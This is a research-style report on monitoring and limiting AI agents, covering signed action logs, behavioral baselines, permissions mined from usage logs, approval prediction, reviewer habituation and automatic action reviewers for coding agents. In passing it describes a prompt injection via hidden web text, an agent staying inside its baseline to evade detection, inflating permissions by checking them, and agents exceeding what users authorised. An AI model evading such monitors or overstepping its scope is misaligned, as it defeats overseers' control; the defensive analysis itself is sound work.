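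Under the draft, the software that runs an agent would sign a record of every action, including the tool the agent used, the details it entered and the outcome. Each record would carry a number and a digital fingerprint of the previous record, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap. A monitoring program would compare each action with two baselines, one covering the last 24 hours and one covering 90 days. It would also compare the agent with other agents that do similar work.

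The result is a score from 0, for behavior identical to the baseline, to 1, for the largest deviation seen while the baseline was being built. It combines how fast the agent acts, what category of action it takes, which tool it chooses, and how well the action fits the peer group. The household's €60 payment to a new payee could look normal on all four measures, because the agent and its peers make payments every week with the same tool and at the same pace.

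The draft's minimum baseline includes how concentrated the agent's payments are, measured by the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares going to each payee. But this index is a poor way to detect a new payee. If an agent has paid ten suppliers ten times each, its index is 0.1. After one payment to an unknown eleventh payee, the index falls to 0.098, so a rule that flags a sudden rise in concentration would miss the payment. A builder who thought of it could add a check for new payees, since the record includes the recipient's name.

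The compulsory fields also identify the agent and the system running it, but not the person it acts for. A company that wanted to know whether a request was normal for that person would have to add this itself. It would be worth the effort, because baselines for the user, the agent and the organization detect different problems. In an accounting firm where every employee has an assistant, they might give these results:

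| Event | User's requests | Agent's actions | Rest of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief logs in as an employee and asks the assistant for client files | Unusual | May look normal | May look normal |
| Hidden text on a web page tells the assistant to forward emails | Normal | Unusual | Unusual |
| The assistant exports a year of invoices for the annual accounts | Unusual | Unusual | Normal in January |
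| A new model version makes every assistant delete old drafts | Normal | Unusual | Normal, since all have changed |
| Every assistant overpays the same supplier, as the staff always did | Normal | Normal | Normal |

The organization's baseline clears the annual accounts, which the other two baselines would flag. It would also clear the new model version, which would be a mistake if nobody wanted the drafts deleted. None of the three catches the overpayment. Sharif acknowledges this limit, saying the method cannot detect a malicious agent whose behavior always stays within its baseline.

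### Steady agents and general-purpose ones

An agent that does one job should be easier to profile than a person. Holidays and new babies don't disrupt its routine, and it produces far more data. Identical copies of it also make an excellent peer group for comparison. Schonlau and colleagues point out that odd behavior is easier to spot in a uniform group than in one as varied as theirs, where almost half of the commands in the training data came from just one user each.

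Changes of habit are also easier to handle in agents than in people, who rarely tell their bank before they change how they shop. A company knows when it updates an agent, and Sharif would require a signed record of every update so that the monitor can distinguish planned changes from unexplained ones.

More data can also mean more false alarms. Sharif puts agents' activity at ten to a thousand times that of human users. The slow Unix user above caused 0.15 false alarms a week at a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. An agent with ten to a thousand times that user's activity would cause between 1.5 and 150 a week, unless its steadier behavior allowed a much lower rate.

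A general-purpose assistant may have very little of that steadiness, because its behavior depends on what its user asks for. An invoice agent that makes 50 payments a day, with a standard deviation of 2, would score 5 on a day it made 60. A general assistant might also average 50 actions a day, but with a standard deviation of 40, because some days it only checks the calendar and on others it plans a wedding. It could take 150 actions in a day and still score only 2.5. Such a wide baseline means fewer needless questions for the user, but it also leaves room for a lot of unwanted activity.

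The monitor could narrow the baseline by sorting the assistant's work by task and comparing a travel booking only with earlier travel bookings. But each baseline would then contain less data. After a year of varied requests, the record may contain only three trips abroad to compare with a fourth. Somebody would also have to decide where one kind of task ends and another begins.

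## Cloud permissions cut back to what was used

Companies can also use the logs they check for unusual activity to decide what an account should be allowed to do. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage, offer tools that find the permissions an account hasn't used and help remove them. These tools are the clearest everyday example of using past behavior to limit what an account can do.

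Their goal is least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions needed for the job. This limits the damage if a thief takes over the account or its owner makes a mistake. The principle is hard to follow because there are so many permissions to choose from. Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *IAM Policy Autopilot*, count more than 20,000 distinct actions across over 400 AWS services. Administrators therefore tend to hand out large bundles of permissions, called roles. In an example from Google Cloud, an administrator gives a colleague named Anita a role with more than two thousand permissions without understanding what she needs.

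### From a log to a narrower policy

On AWS, an administrator can have a tool write a policy, which lists what an account may do, based on the account's activity over a chosen period of up to 90 days. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a last step in which the administrator reviews and edits the policy. This step matters because, according to an answer on AWS's user forum, *does the iam access analyzer consider data events*, generated policies leave out individual actions on stored data, such as reading a file.

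Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that compares the permissions in each of an account's roles with those the account used in the last 90 days, then suggests removing the role or replacing it with a narrower one. By default, the tool waits until it has 90 days of data, but administrators can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days for some roles, which may make its suggestions less accurate. A person has to accept or dismiss each suggestion. But an administrator who didn't know what Anita needed when assigning her roles may not know which of her unused permissions matter.

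Google's tool also keeps some unused permissions. If many customers who use permissions A and B also use C, it may keep C for someone who has so far used only A and B. This relies on other people's behavior, as did the household estimate that let the assistant pay the plumber. It is safer here because the tool never suggests increasing an account's permissions, except for some of Google's own service accounts.

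Android phones automatically apply a cruder version of this. If someone doesn't open an app for a few months, the phone withdraws its access to things like the camera and location, and the app has to request access again when the person next uses it. An app that someone opens every day keeps its camera access even if it never takes a picture.

### Testing policies on the following weeks

Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, tested how well past use predicts future need. They used 16 months of AWS logs from a software company, covering 4.7 million actions by 38 people. The company had let everyone do everything, so the logs showed what people did when no policy restricted them. They excluded accounts used by programs because the activity on those accounts was so consistent that a policy copied straight from the log worked well.

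People were much less predictable. The average user took about 66 different kinds of action in the first month and 168 over all 16 months, so a one-month window misses a lot of what people eventually do.

Each test built a policy from one observation window and scored it on the period that followed. The first score is the share of attempted actions that the policy allowed. The second is the share of unneeded permissions that it granted. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible permissions and a policy grants 50 of them. Over the next month the user makes 2,000 requests. The policy allows 1,999, which use 30 of the 50 permissions, and refuses one, which needs a permission outside the 50. The first score is 1,999/2,000, or 99.95%. The user needed 31 permissions in total, which leaves 969 unneeded. The policy granted 20 of those, so the second score is 20/969, or 2.1%.

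The first score counts every request, so an action someone takes 500 times weighs 500 times as much as one they take once. Even if the refused request were the annual tax return, the policy would still score 99.95%. The second score can also look better than it is. Most of the experiments had 510 million possible combinations of user, action and circumstances, so an excess of 1% would mean the policy allowed about five million combinations that nobody used.

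The simplest method gave each user the permissions they had used during the window. *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) compared this method with two machine learning methods, and it did quite well when both kinds of error mattered equally. In the 2019 experiments, its windows ranged from 3 to 120 days. With longer windows, it refused fewer needed actions but granted more permissions that users didn't need.

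The newer method looks for patterns. If Alice always starts computers in one region, it can write a rule that lets her start computers only there. It keeps adding whichever rule best balances covering the log against granting excess permission, until every logged action is covered. The way the policy described actions mattered more than the length of the log. With 30 days of data, the newer method refused fewer needed actions than the simple method did with 120 days. It could also leave less excess permission than the simple method did with three days.

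Window length made little difference to the newer method. Sanders and Yue summarized both errors in a single score, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.9963 with a 7-day window, 0.9993 with 30 days, and 0.9987 with 60 days.

The closest thing to a replication comes from Amazon. In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding et al. (2024) ran their tool on 11 roles from coworkers' accounts, each with three months of logs. The tool tightened the existing policies as far as it could while still allowing every logged request. It removed 76% of the permitted actions on average, and cut one role from 726 actions to 20.

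To check that the tool hadn't just memorized the log, the researchers built policies from the first part of each log and tested them on all of it. Policies built from the first half allowed every request. One role's policy, built from the first tenth, allowed only 62%. In cases like this, the early part of the log showed accounts creating things that they didn't delete or move until later.

These are good results for work that repeats within weeks, but a three-month log can't test anything that happens once a year. Results also depend on how much of the possible activity the log contains. In one set of experiments in *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019), the logs held 7% of all possible requests, and the resulting policies correctly authorized at least 40% of future requests, and 80% in some cases. The paper recommends using such tools to help administrators, not replace them.

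### An annual tax return and a disaster every five years

Suppose a small company's assistant files the tax return on 30 April each year and restores the company's systems from backup about once every five years. Its permissions depend on a 90-day window of use.

The tax filing drops out of the window at the end of July. If an administrator reviews the assistant's permissions on a random day, there is a 75% chance that the filing permission looks unused and a 95% chance that the restore permission does. With quarterly reviews, both would come up for removal before anyone needed them again.

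A mistaken removal does much more harm when it blocks the restore than when it blocks the tax filing. An administrator can give the tax filing its permission back the same day, but if the restore fails, the company stays offline, and the administrator may be unable to fix the policy because the login system is down too.

A longer window solves only the tax problem. It has to cover slightly more than a year, because a company that files on 10 April one year and 30 April the next goes 385 days between filings. Even five years isn't enough for disasters. If they happen at random, once every five years on average, the chance that a window of w years contains none is e^(−w/5), which is 37% for five years. Getting that chance below 5% would require a window of about 15 years, and the assistant would keep every permission it had used even once in that time.

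Another option is to choose which days go into the window. The patent application *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System* (Sanders and Yue, 2020) describes a window for weekend work that reaches back until it includes enough weekend days. A company could do the same with months and compare this April with earlier Aprils. That would cover the tax return, but it wouldn't help with disasters, which can happen at any time of year.

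Administrators usually handle foreseeable cases with a protected exception. AWS's *Dynamically generate an IAM policy with IAM Access Analyzer* describes a system that keeps rewriting a policy to match current activity and adds the administrator's allow and deny rules each time. One such rule could keep the tax permission all year. The authority then comes from the administrator's decision rather than the log, and the administrator has to think of the case in advance. Google's method of drawing on other customers' patterns of use could help when the administrator forgets, since many companies file tax returns. It is less likely to help with disasters, because Google discards patterns that are rare across its customers.

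Companies often set up a separate emergency account that can restore their systems after a disaster and that nobody uses for daily work. When an engineer opens it, they give a reason, the system alerts a second person and logs every action, and the access expires after a few hours. Someone reviews the log afterwards. The training company Cybr notes in *least privilege* that something created for emergencies may show no use because no emergency has occurred, so administrators should exempt this account from the usual cuts.

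The expiry matters because temporary access without one becomes permanent in practice, as Microsoft warns in its July 2026 guidance on permissions for AI agents. Keeping the account separate is also important. If the assistant restored the systems under its everyday account, then for the next 90 days the log would make overwriting the company's data look necessary, and a policy generated from that log would allow it.

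A household can usually manage with less, because the assistant can phone its principal when the boiler fails. The two could agree beforehand that if the principal is on a plane, the assistant may spend up to €1,000 to restore heating or stop a leak, provided it reports the payment immediately. But the assistant shouldn't be the only judge of whether there is an emergency, or it could use the exception to get around its other limits.

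### Excess that someone used

Cutting permissions back to past use removes excess permissions only if nobody used them. An employee who has been reading colleagues' salary files every week keeps that permission, because the log shows regular use. In a footnote, D'Antoni and colleagues say their method assumes that the logs contain no malicious requests. They consider this reasonable because companies often run an application privately before releasing it. The assumption is less reasonable for an assistant that has had access to someone's real email for months.

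Google faces the same problem with permissions that let one program act as another. An intruder can use these permissions to move from project to project. Google's tool flags them, but it can't safely suggest removing one that a program is using.

Google counts a permission as used even if an account only checks whether it has that permission. An agent that checked all its permissions at the start of every session would make all of them look necessary.

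Filieri and colleagues point out that a company that wants to use a log to narrow an application's permissions must first run it with broad ones. An AI assistant limited this way would have the most freedom in the first months, when its principal knows least about how it behaves, and what it does in that period would determine its later limits.

### Limits written for the task

The alternative is to base permissions on the agent's purpose. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this with websites' existing login systems in *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*. The user proves their identity to a login provider and registers the agent there. The user then issues a delegation token, a digital credential that specifies what the agent may do. When the agent tries to buy a plane ticket, for example, the airline can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom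 the agent acts for, and whether that user has authorized the purchase.

The service can then enforce the limit itself. South and colleagues contrast this with giving an agent a credit card number and telling it to stay within a budget, which works only if the agent follows the instruction and nobody tricks it. They also suggest separate credentials for separate parts of life, so that an assistant can't fill in a personal form with information from work documents.

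Microsoft similarly advises companies to give each agent its own identity, a named human owner and a role built around a small task, such as drafting a support ticket. Reading and changing data should require different roles, and deleting or exporting data should require further approval. If a job requires more permissions, the agent should have them only until the job is done. Without these controls, Microsoft says, permissions grow when a team lets an agent read data, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than intended.

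Suppose a household writes this scope for its assistant: pay bills and repairs up to €1,000, file the tax return, email the accountant, and leave private messages alone. The assistant previously had full access and routinely read private messages to find delivery dates.

| Action | Limited to the last 90 days of use | Limited to the written scope |
|---|---|---|
| Filing the tax return, a year after the last one | Refused | Allowed |
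| €900 boiler repair | Refused | Allowed |
| Reading private messages | Allowed | Refused |
| Statements to the accountant's hijacked mailbox | Allowed | Allowed |

The comparison makes the written scope look better than it is, because its author thought of taxes and repairs in advance. Anticipating such things is as hard here as it is with signed purchase mandates.

AI could help write permission policies. South and colleagues propose turning permissions that people state in ordinary language into precise rules. But Filieri and colleagues found that language models writing AWS policies make mistakes such as leaving out permissions a program needs, adding conditions that are too strict, and inventing terms that don't exist.

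Filieri and colleagues' own tool works out permissions from a program's source code, and the resulting policies were sufficient to run 9 of 10 test applications. This method can find the annual tax filing before it has ever happened, because the instruction to file is in the code. A general-purpose assistant has no code that sets out its tasks in advance, since it decides what to do only when its user asks for something.

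Written scopes and records of use can also work together. Microsoft recommends regular reviews that remove stale permissions, even from agents with narrow roles. For an assistant whose principal is easy to reach, it might work better to keep a permission in the scope after 90 days without use, but require the assistant to ask before using it again. The assistant would then have to ask about the tax return once a year.

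## Predicting approvals from earlier approvals

Each time an assistant asks for permission, the answer adds to a record of what its principal has allowed. A system could learn from these answers and stop asking once it can predict the next one. Approvals have an advantage over a baseline of the principal's own conduct because the principal addresses them to the assistant, but it is difficult to work out what they tell it.

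### A month of questions on Android phones

Smartphones had this problem before AI assistants did. Android 6.0 asked the user the first time an app wanted sensitive data such as their location, then applied the answer to all of that app's later requests for the same data. So someone who let a map app use their location to find a restaurant also let it use their location while running in the background.

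Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tested how well such first answers matched what people wanted later. They modified the phones of 131 people and collected data for an average of 32 days each in early 2016. About once a day, each phone showed a prompt asking whether the person would have allowed a request that an app had just made. People wanted to refuse 60% of the 4,224 requests they saw.

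For the typical person, the first answer agreed with later ones about 85% of the time. The researchers tried to do better with a classifier, a program that learned to sort requests into "allow" and "refuse" using:

- the request itself, including the type of data, the time of day and whether the app was visible on the screen
- the person's general phone habits, such as how they locked the screen and how often they made calls
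- how often the person had refused similar requests before

Earlier refusals helped the classifier most, giving it a median accuracy of 92%, compared with 84% when it used phone habits instead. The name of the app requesting the data didn't help. People seemed to care more about whether they were using that app and what else was on the screen. An assistant could look for similar clues. For example, a request to pay the plumber is less surprising while the person is discussing a broken boiler than at three in the morning.

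The best version started with other people's answers, then asked each new user about the first request of each kind. After 12 questions, its error rate was 3.2%, compared with 15.4% for reusing first answers, which took about as many questions. By then the average person had already seen most of the kinds of request they would get, so the result mainly applies to familiar requests.

Participants also varied widely around these medians. Just over half gave the same answer, whether allow or refuse, to more than 90% of requests, whatever the circumstances. Wijesekera and colleagues call these people Defaulters, and they are easy to predict. The others, called Contextuals, seemed to think about each request and were harder to predict. Reusing their first answer was right only 64% of the time. The classifier removed 43% of those errors but was still wrong about one time in five.

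Small error rates also add up. The phones recorded a sensitive request about every six seconds, or 14,400 a day, so an error rate of 3.2% would mean about 460 wrong decisions a day. At that rate, an assistant that takes 20 actions a day would make four or five wrong decisions a week.

### What people would let an AI agent share

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* applies the same idea to AI assistants. The researchers asked 205 Americans, recruited online, to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant got 20 of 65 scenarios the researchers had written, which covered eight areas of life, including travel, health and finance. In a quarter of these, the assistant also requested data it didn't need. For each piece of data, the participant could choose "always share", "share, but ask me next time", "don't share, but ask me next time" or "never share".

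The researchers then predicted people's answers in two ways. In the first, a language model made predictions from the person's earlier answers, age group, education, sex, and attitudes to privacy and AI. The second was collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products. It finds people who have given similar answers and predicts from their choices. The researchers also combined the two methods by adding the most confident collaborative filtering predictions to the language model's instructions.

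| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy when most confident | Share of requests covered when most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own earlier choices | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Similar people's choices | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Both | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Adding similar people's choices to the person's own improved overall accuracy by less than a percentage point. For the most confident predictions, using only similar people's choices worked best, probably because the easiest requests were ones nearly everyone agreed on, such as sharing hobbies or fitness goals. But collaborative filtering, which predicts from similar people's choices, can't predict choices about a type of data that nobody in its records has been asked about, whereas the language model can.

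The combined version shared 15.2% of the data people had refused to share and withheld 14.8% of the data they had allowed. The test contained 2,319 refusals and 5,244 permissions, so these rates amount to roughly 350 wrongful disclosures and 780 needless refusals. A system that always said yes would have been right 69% of the time while disclosing everything people wanted to keep private.

Both kinds of error depended on how many earlier scenarios the model received. The ranges below overlap because the researchers gave it a fixed fraction of each person's history, and some histories were longer than others.

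| Earlier scenarios available | Refused data that the model shared | Allowed data that the model withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

With no history, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than always predicting yes would have been. It learned much of what people would share from a few answers. It was slower to learn what they would withhold, and its error on those cases was still falling when the data ran out. An assistant with a new user should therefore require more confidence to share something than to withhold it.

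Accuracy also varied a lot between people and types of data. The model made no errors for 12.7% of people but averaged about 70% accuracy for the 20% it predicted worst. Its accuracy was 49% for one person, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. For payment card details, accuracy was 59%, mainly because the model withheld 87.5% of what people would have shared. Withholding too much is safer than sharing too much, but it would make a shopping assistant frustrating to use.

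A more serious limitation is that the prediction test left out requests where people wanted the assistant to ask again next time. On average, these made up 55% of requests, while people chose "always share" for 33.8% and "never share" for 10.7%. The 85.1% therefore applies only where people had already settled on a standing rule, and the model had no way to predict that someone wanted to be asked.

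A correct prediction can also repeat a mistake. When participants wrongly thought that the assistant needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A model that copies these decisions scores well but shares data that the assistant doesn't need.

### Answers without consequences

People's real choices may differ from those they made in either study. On the Android phones, apps got the data even when people refused. Wijesekera and colleagues expect that people would refuse less if refusing made their apps stop working. With the imaginary assistant, people may have approved more than they really would because nobody's passport number was at risk, or less because the researchers had asked about privacy beforehand and warned them to be careful.

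Participants also gave all their answers to the imaginary assistant in a session of about 18 minutes, too short to show the changes of mind that the digital-twin research found over a few weeks. A developer could get better evidence from a working assistant that predicts the user's answer before each question, keeps the prediction hidden, asks anyway and then compares the prediction with the answer. This would require no extra questions.

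### How coding assistants decide what to ask

Coding assistants already collect real approvals in large numbers. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. A program that always answered yes would therefore predict their decisions more accurately than the Android classifier predicted its users' decisions, but it would never block anything. This makes accuracy in predicting approvals a poor measure of safety.

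Anthropic has since made an automatic mode the default for individual and team subscribers. It lets Claude Code read files, edit the current project, and run commands that match a narrow rule the user wrote. A second language model reviews all other actions. It is given the user's messages and the agent's actions in the current session, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. It treats whatever the agent decided on its own as unauthorized unless the user has said otherwise. When it blocks an action, Claude tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

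In Anthropic's tests, this reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Although Anthropic notes that "one approval isn't a pattern", the reviewer sometimes treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as consent to the new one.

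*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't use the network. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent considers what the user intended, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely effects. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, this changes who reviews a request but not the sandbox's limits.

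In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and asked the user about three, so the user got three questions instead of 720. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did too much. When OpenAI ran the reviewer on requests that users had approved, it agreed with about 99% of them. This shows that the reviewer rarely gets in the way, but not that the users were right to approve those requests.

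Neither company describes using a person's approvals from past sessions to predict the next one. Both products rely on the current task, general policies and rules that the user has written. Hedwig, the research coding agent mentioned earlier, however, learns guidelines from each developer's decisions.

Anthropic overrides some permissions that users have explicitly given. As of June 2026, about 43% of active command-line users had a rule allowing the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which lets it do almost anything. Another 5% allowed every command. Automatic mode sets these rules aside because they would let dangerous commands skip the review.

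### Earned trust or inattention?

People may approve more over time because the agent has proved reliable or because they have stopped looking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence of earned trust. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each step in advance and experienced users watching the work and stepping in when necessary. People who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less.

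However, interruptions are an imperfect sign of supervision. The most common reason for interrupting was to give Claude technical information or correct it (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions were therefore about getting the work done, not about what Claude was allowed to do. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The results among Anthropic's own staff are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

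Evidence from people who review AI-written code is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes proposed by AI agents to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

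Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, since people who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers comment when they find faults, so fewer comments could also mean better code. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. They found that approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, which is some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation. It isn't decisive, because each reviewer gained experience as the agents improved.

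Earlier research on warnings points toward inattention. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), people pay less attention to a warning as they see it repeatedly, and seeing a request doesn't guarantee they understand it. An experiment can separate the two explanations if the researchers know which requests people should refuse. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers who were using a coding assistant. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

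Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue during the session can't be the main reason for the misses. They weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than real users.

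Some prompts don't tell people what they need to know, so some approvals reflect neither trust nor inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains, which even a careful reader may not be able to tell from the prompt.

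Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which are easier to judge. Rejecting a plan may often mean only that they want changes, but the gap still suggests that the same people can review plans attentively and permission requests carelessly.

### What an approval rate can't show

Suppose a share u of an assistant's requests are unwanted, and the person properly considers a share a of all requests. They refuse the unwanted requests that they consider and approve everything else. They then refuse a × u of all requests. Two people with very different habits can produce the same record:

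| Out of 100 requests | Considers every request | Considers one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted requests | 3 | 30 |
| Refused | 3 | 3 |
| Approved | 97 | 97 |
| Approved but unwanted | 0 | 27 |

A system that treats past approvals as consent would learn the same thing from both people. Of the permissions it learned from the second person, 28% would be for things that person didn't want. More data wouldn't help, since the person would keep approving requests in the same way.

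Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described how time pressure affected their scrutiny, and the paper advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Refusals are better evidence that someone was paying attention, but they can also be ambiguous. A person who stops an assistant from deleting a folder may want to keep that folder or may object to the assistant deleting anything. The paper recommends letting people say which they mean.

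An assistant could also ask how long an approval should last, as the imaginary one did. "Share, but ask me next time" would permit sharing only once. "Always" is stronger evidence, but people may choose it just to stop the questions. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission checks.

The assistant could measure attention directly by occasionally asking to pay an invented company, without ever making the payment. If the person refused half of these test requests and 3% of the real ones, a (the share of requests they check) would be about 0.5, and u (the share of real requests they don't want) would be about 6%. About three of every 97 real requests they approved would then be unwanted.

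The same calculation shows why test results from one group may not apply to another. If Claude Code users were as inattentive as the paid testers, a refusal rate of 3% would mean that 22% of all requests were unwanted. That seems far too high, given that OpenAI's reviewer refuses only about 1% of the requests it sees. Real users are probably more attentive than the testers, or they refuse some harmless commands for other reasons.

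For a single household, test questions would give only a rough estimate. If the assistant asked one a month and the person refused six of 12, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Asking more often would add to the interruptions the system is supposed to reduce, and people would learn to recognize the fakes. People should also agree to the tests beforehand, since few would like to find out that their assistant had been trying to trick them.

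Tracking later reversals doesn't require any tricks. Suppose a person approves 80 of an assistant's first 100 requests and later undoes four of those actions, or 5%. Of the next 100 requests, they approve 97. If they later undo one or two of those 97 actions, the assistant has probably earned the extra approvals. If they undo ten, they have probably stopped checking. For code review, Yu and colleagues similarly suggest showing each reviewer their own approval rate next to the defects found later. They also suggest having a second person check long unbroken runs of approvals.

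This works only for mistakes that people notice and can undo. A person can return shoes or restore a deleted file, but they can't take back bank statements that the assistant has emailed to the wrong address.

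## What a behavioral record gives away about the person

A baseline requires a detailed record of someone's life, which reduces their privacy even if the assistant never makes a mistake. Collecting the record brings together purchases, messages and habits that several companies used to hold separately. Keeping it gives a thief, or a company that finds a new use for it, more time to exploit it. Acting on it can reveal some of its contents to whoever deals with the assistant, even if nobody else opens the record.

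### Recognizing a person from four purchases

A company may remove names from its customers' records before sharing them, for instance to calculate the group averages that fill gaps in a new user's baseline. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, tested how much this protects people, using three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data included the shop, day and price of each purchase and a code for each person, but no names or account numbers.

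Suppose you know that Scott went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant the next day. If only one person in the data did both, you have found Scott's code in the data and can look up everything else he bought. The researchers randomly picked some of each person's purchases and checked whether anyone else had made the same ones. The data's "unicity" is the share of people for whom no one else had.

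Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people, and knowing the approximate prices raised the risk of identification by 22% on average. So few are needed because each purchase rules out nearly everyone else. If one cardholder in 1,000 visited a given shop on a given day, two unrelated visits would match only about one other person among 1.1 million. But people shop near home, which makes their purchases related, so it usually takes a few more than two.

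The researchers then made the data coarser. They replaced each shop with an area containing 350 shops, each day with a 15-day period, and each price with a band such as $5 to $16. Four purchases were then enough to single out fewer than 15% of people, but ten were still enough to single out more than 80%. Coarse data therefore protect people from an outsider who knows little about them, but the protection weakens with each purchase the outsider learns of, and a longer record contains more purchases to match.

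*Assessing data intrusion threats* (Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues, 2015) objected to the word "reidentify" because the study had not linked anyone to a name. It also pointed out that someone who is unique among 1.1 million cardholders may share the same pattern with people elsewhere in the country, and that the data left out purchases made with cash or other banks' cards.

Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, blamed the result partly on poor anonymization. They couldn't get the card data, so they worked with nearly four million hospital records from California. A standard method for such data is k-anonymity, which blurs records until each person shares the same identifying details with at least k − 1 others. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, replied that the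 hospital data bore no resemblance to modern data with many details per person, on which such methods fail. The hospital test used nine identifying details per patient, while a year of shopping contains hundreds. Hardly any two people share them all, so k-anonymity would have to blur almost everything.

Outsiders often know whether their target is in the data, and the objection about doubles is sound only when they don't. In a reply printed with Barth-Jones and colleagues' letter, de Montjoye and Pentland describe a retailer that receives a bank's anonymized records and matches them with its own loyalty-card data. A shop that takes orders from an assistant is in a similar position, because it knows which service the customer uses. But it sees only purchases from its own branches, which narrow the search less than purchases from four unrelated shops would.

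All of this concerns copies without names. The assistant's own copy has the person's name on it, so anyone who steals it doesn't need to work out whose it is.

### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent's decisions can reveal what is in a record even if nobody can open it. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested what an outsider can learn from an agent that draws on a hidden record of its user. The outsider, such as a service provider the agent has to deal with, can send ordinary requests and see the agent's replies and visible actions, but can't see its memory or ask what it remembers.

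The UMPeek method looks for choices the agent made that the request left open. Suppose the outsider asks for restaurant suggestions without mentioning diet, and the agent suggests vegetarian places. The user may be vegetarian, or the answer may be a coincidence. The outsider repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then asks the agent to arrange catering. A vegetarian menu supports the hypothesis, while a meat-heavy one counts against it. UMPeek chooses each request to distinguish between the remaining explanations, and drops any claim that a later choice contradicts.

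Li and colleagues tried this on agents that ran on the language model Qwen3-14B with three different memory systems, in 48,969 test cases. They scored each attempt with F1 = 2m / (r + s), where r is the number of relevant facts about the user, s is the number of claims the outsider makes, and m is the number of claims that match a fact. With five facts, five claims and three claims that match, the score is 0.6. UMPeek averaged 0.619 with up to 16 follow-up requests, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.100.

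Most of the information came from choosing the follow-up requests well, as a smaller set of cases shows:

| What the outsider used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Text of the first reply only | 0.003 |
| First interaction and public information, no follow-ups | 0.153 |
| About 15 follow-ups in a fixed order | 0.281 |
| About 15 follow-ups chosen to test hypotheses | 0.651 |

A stranger who deals with an assistant once would usually learn little about its user, but a supplier who deals with it every week could learn a lot. Knowing facts about the user didn't let an outsider predict most of the agent's later choices. UMPeek scored 0.289 at predicting them, about twice the score of the best alternative.

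The method also worked on memory services from Google, AWS and the company Mem0. With only three requests, it averaged 0.500, against 0.180 for the next best method. When an outsider asked one agent for lesser-known places in Iceland, the agent focused on places good for photographs, which revealed the user's interest in travel photography. These tests covered just 20 facts per service, and the researchers had first confirmed that the service had stored each one. The users were invented, and real people's preferences may be harder to infer.

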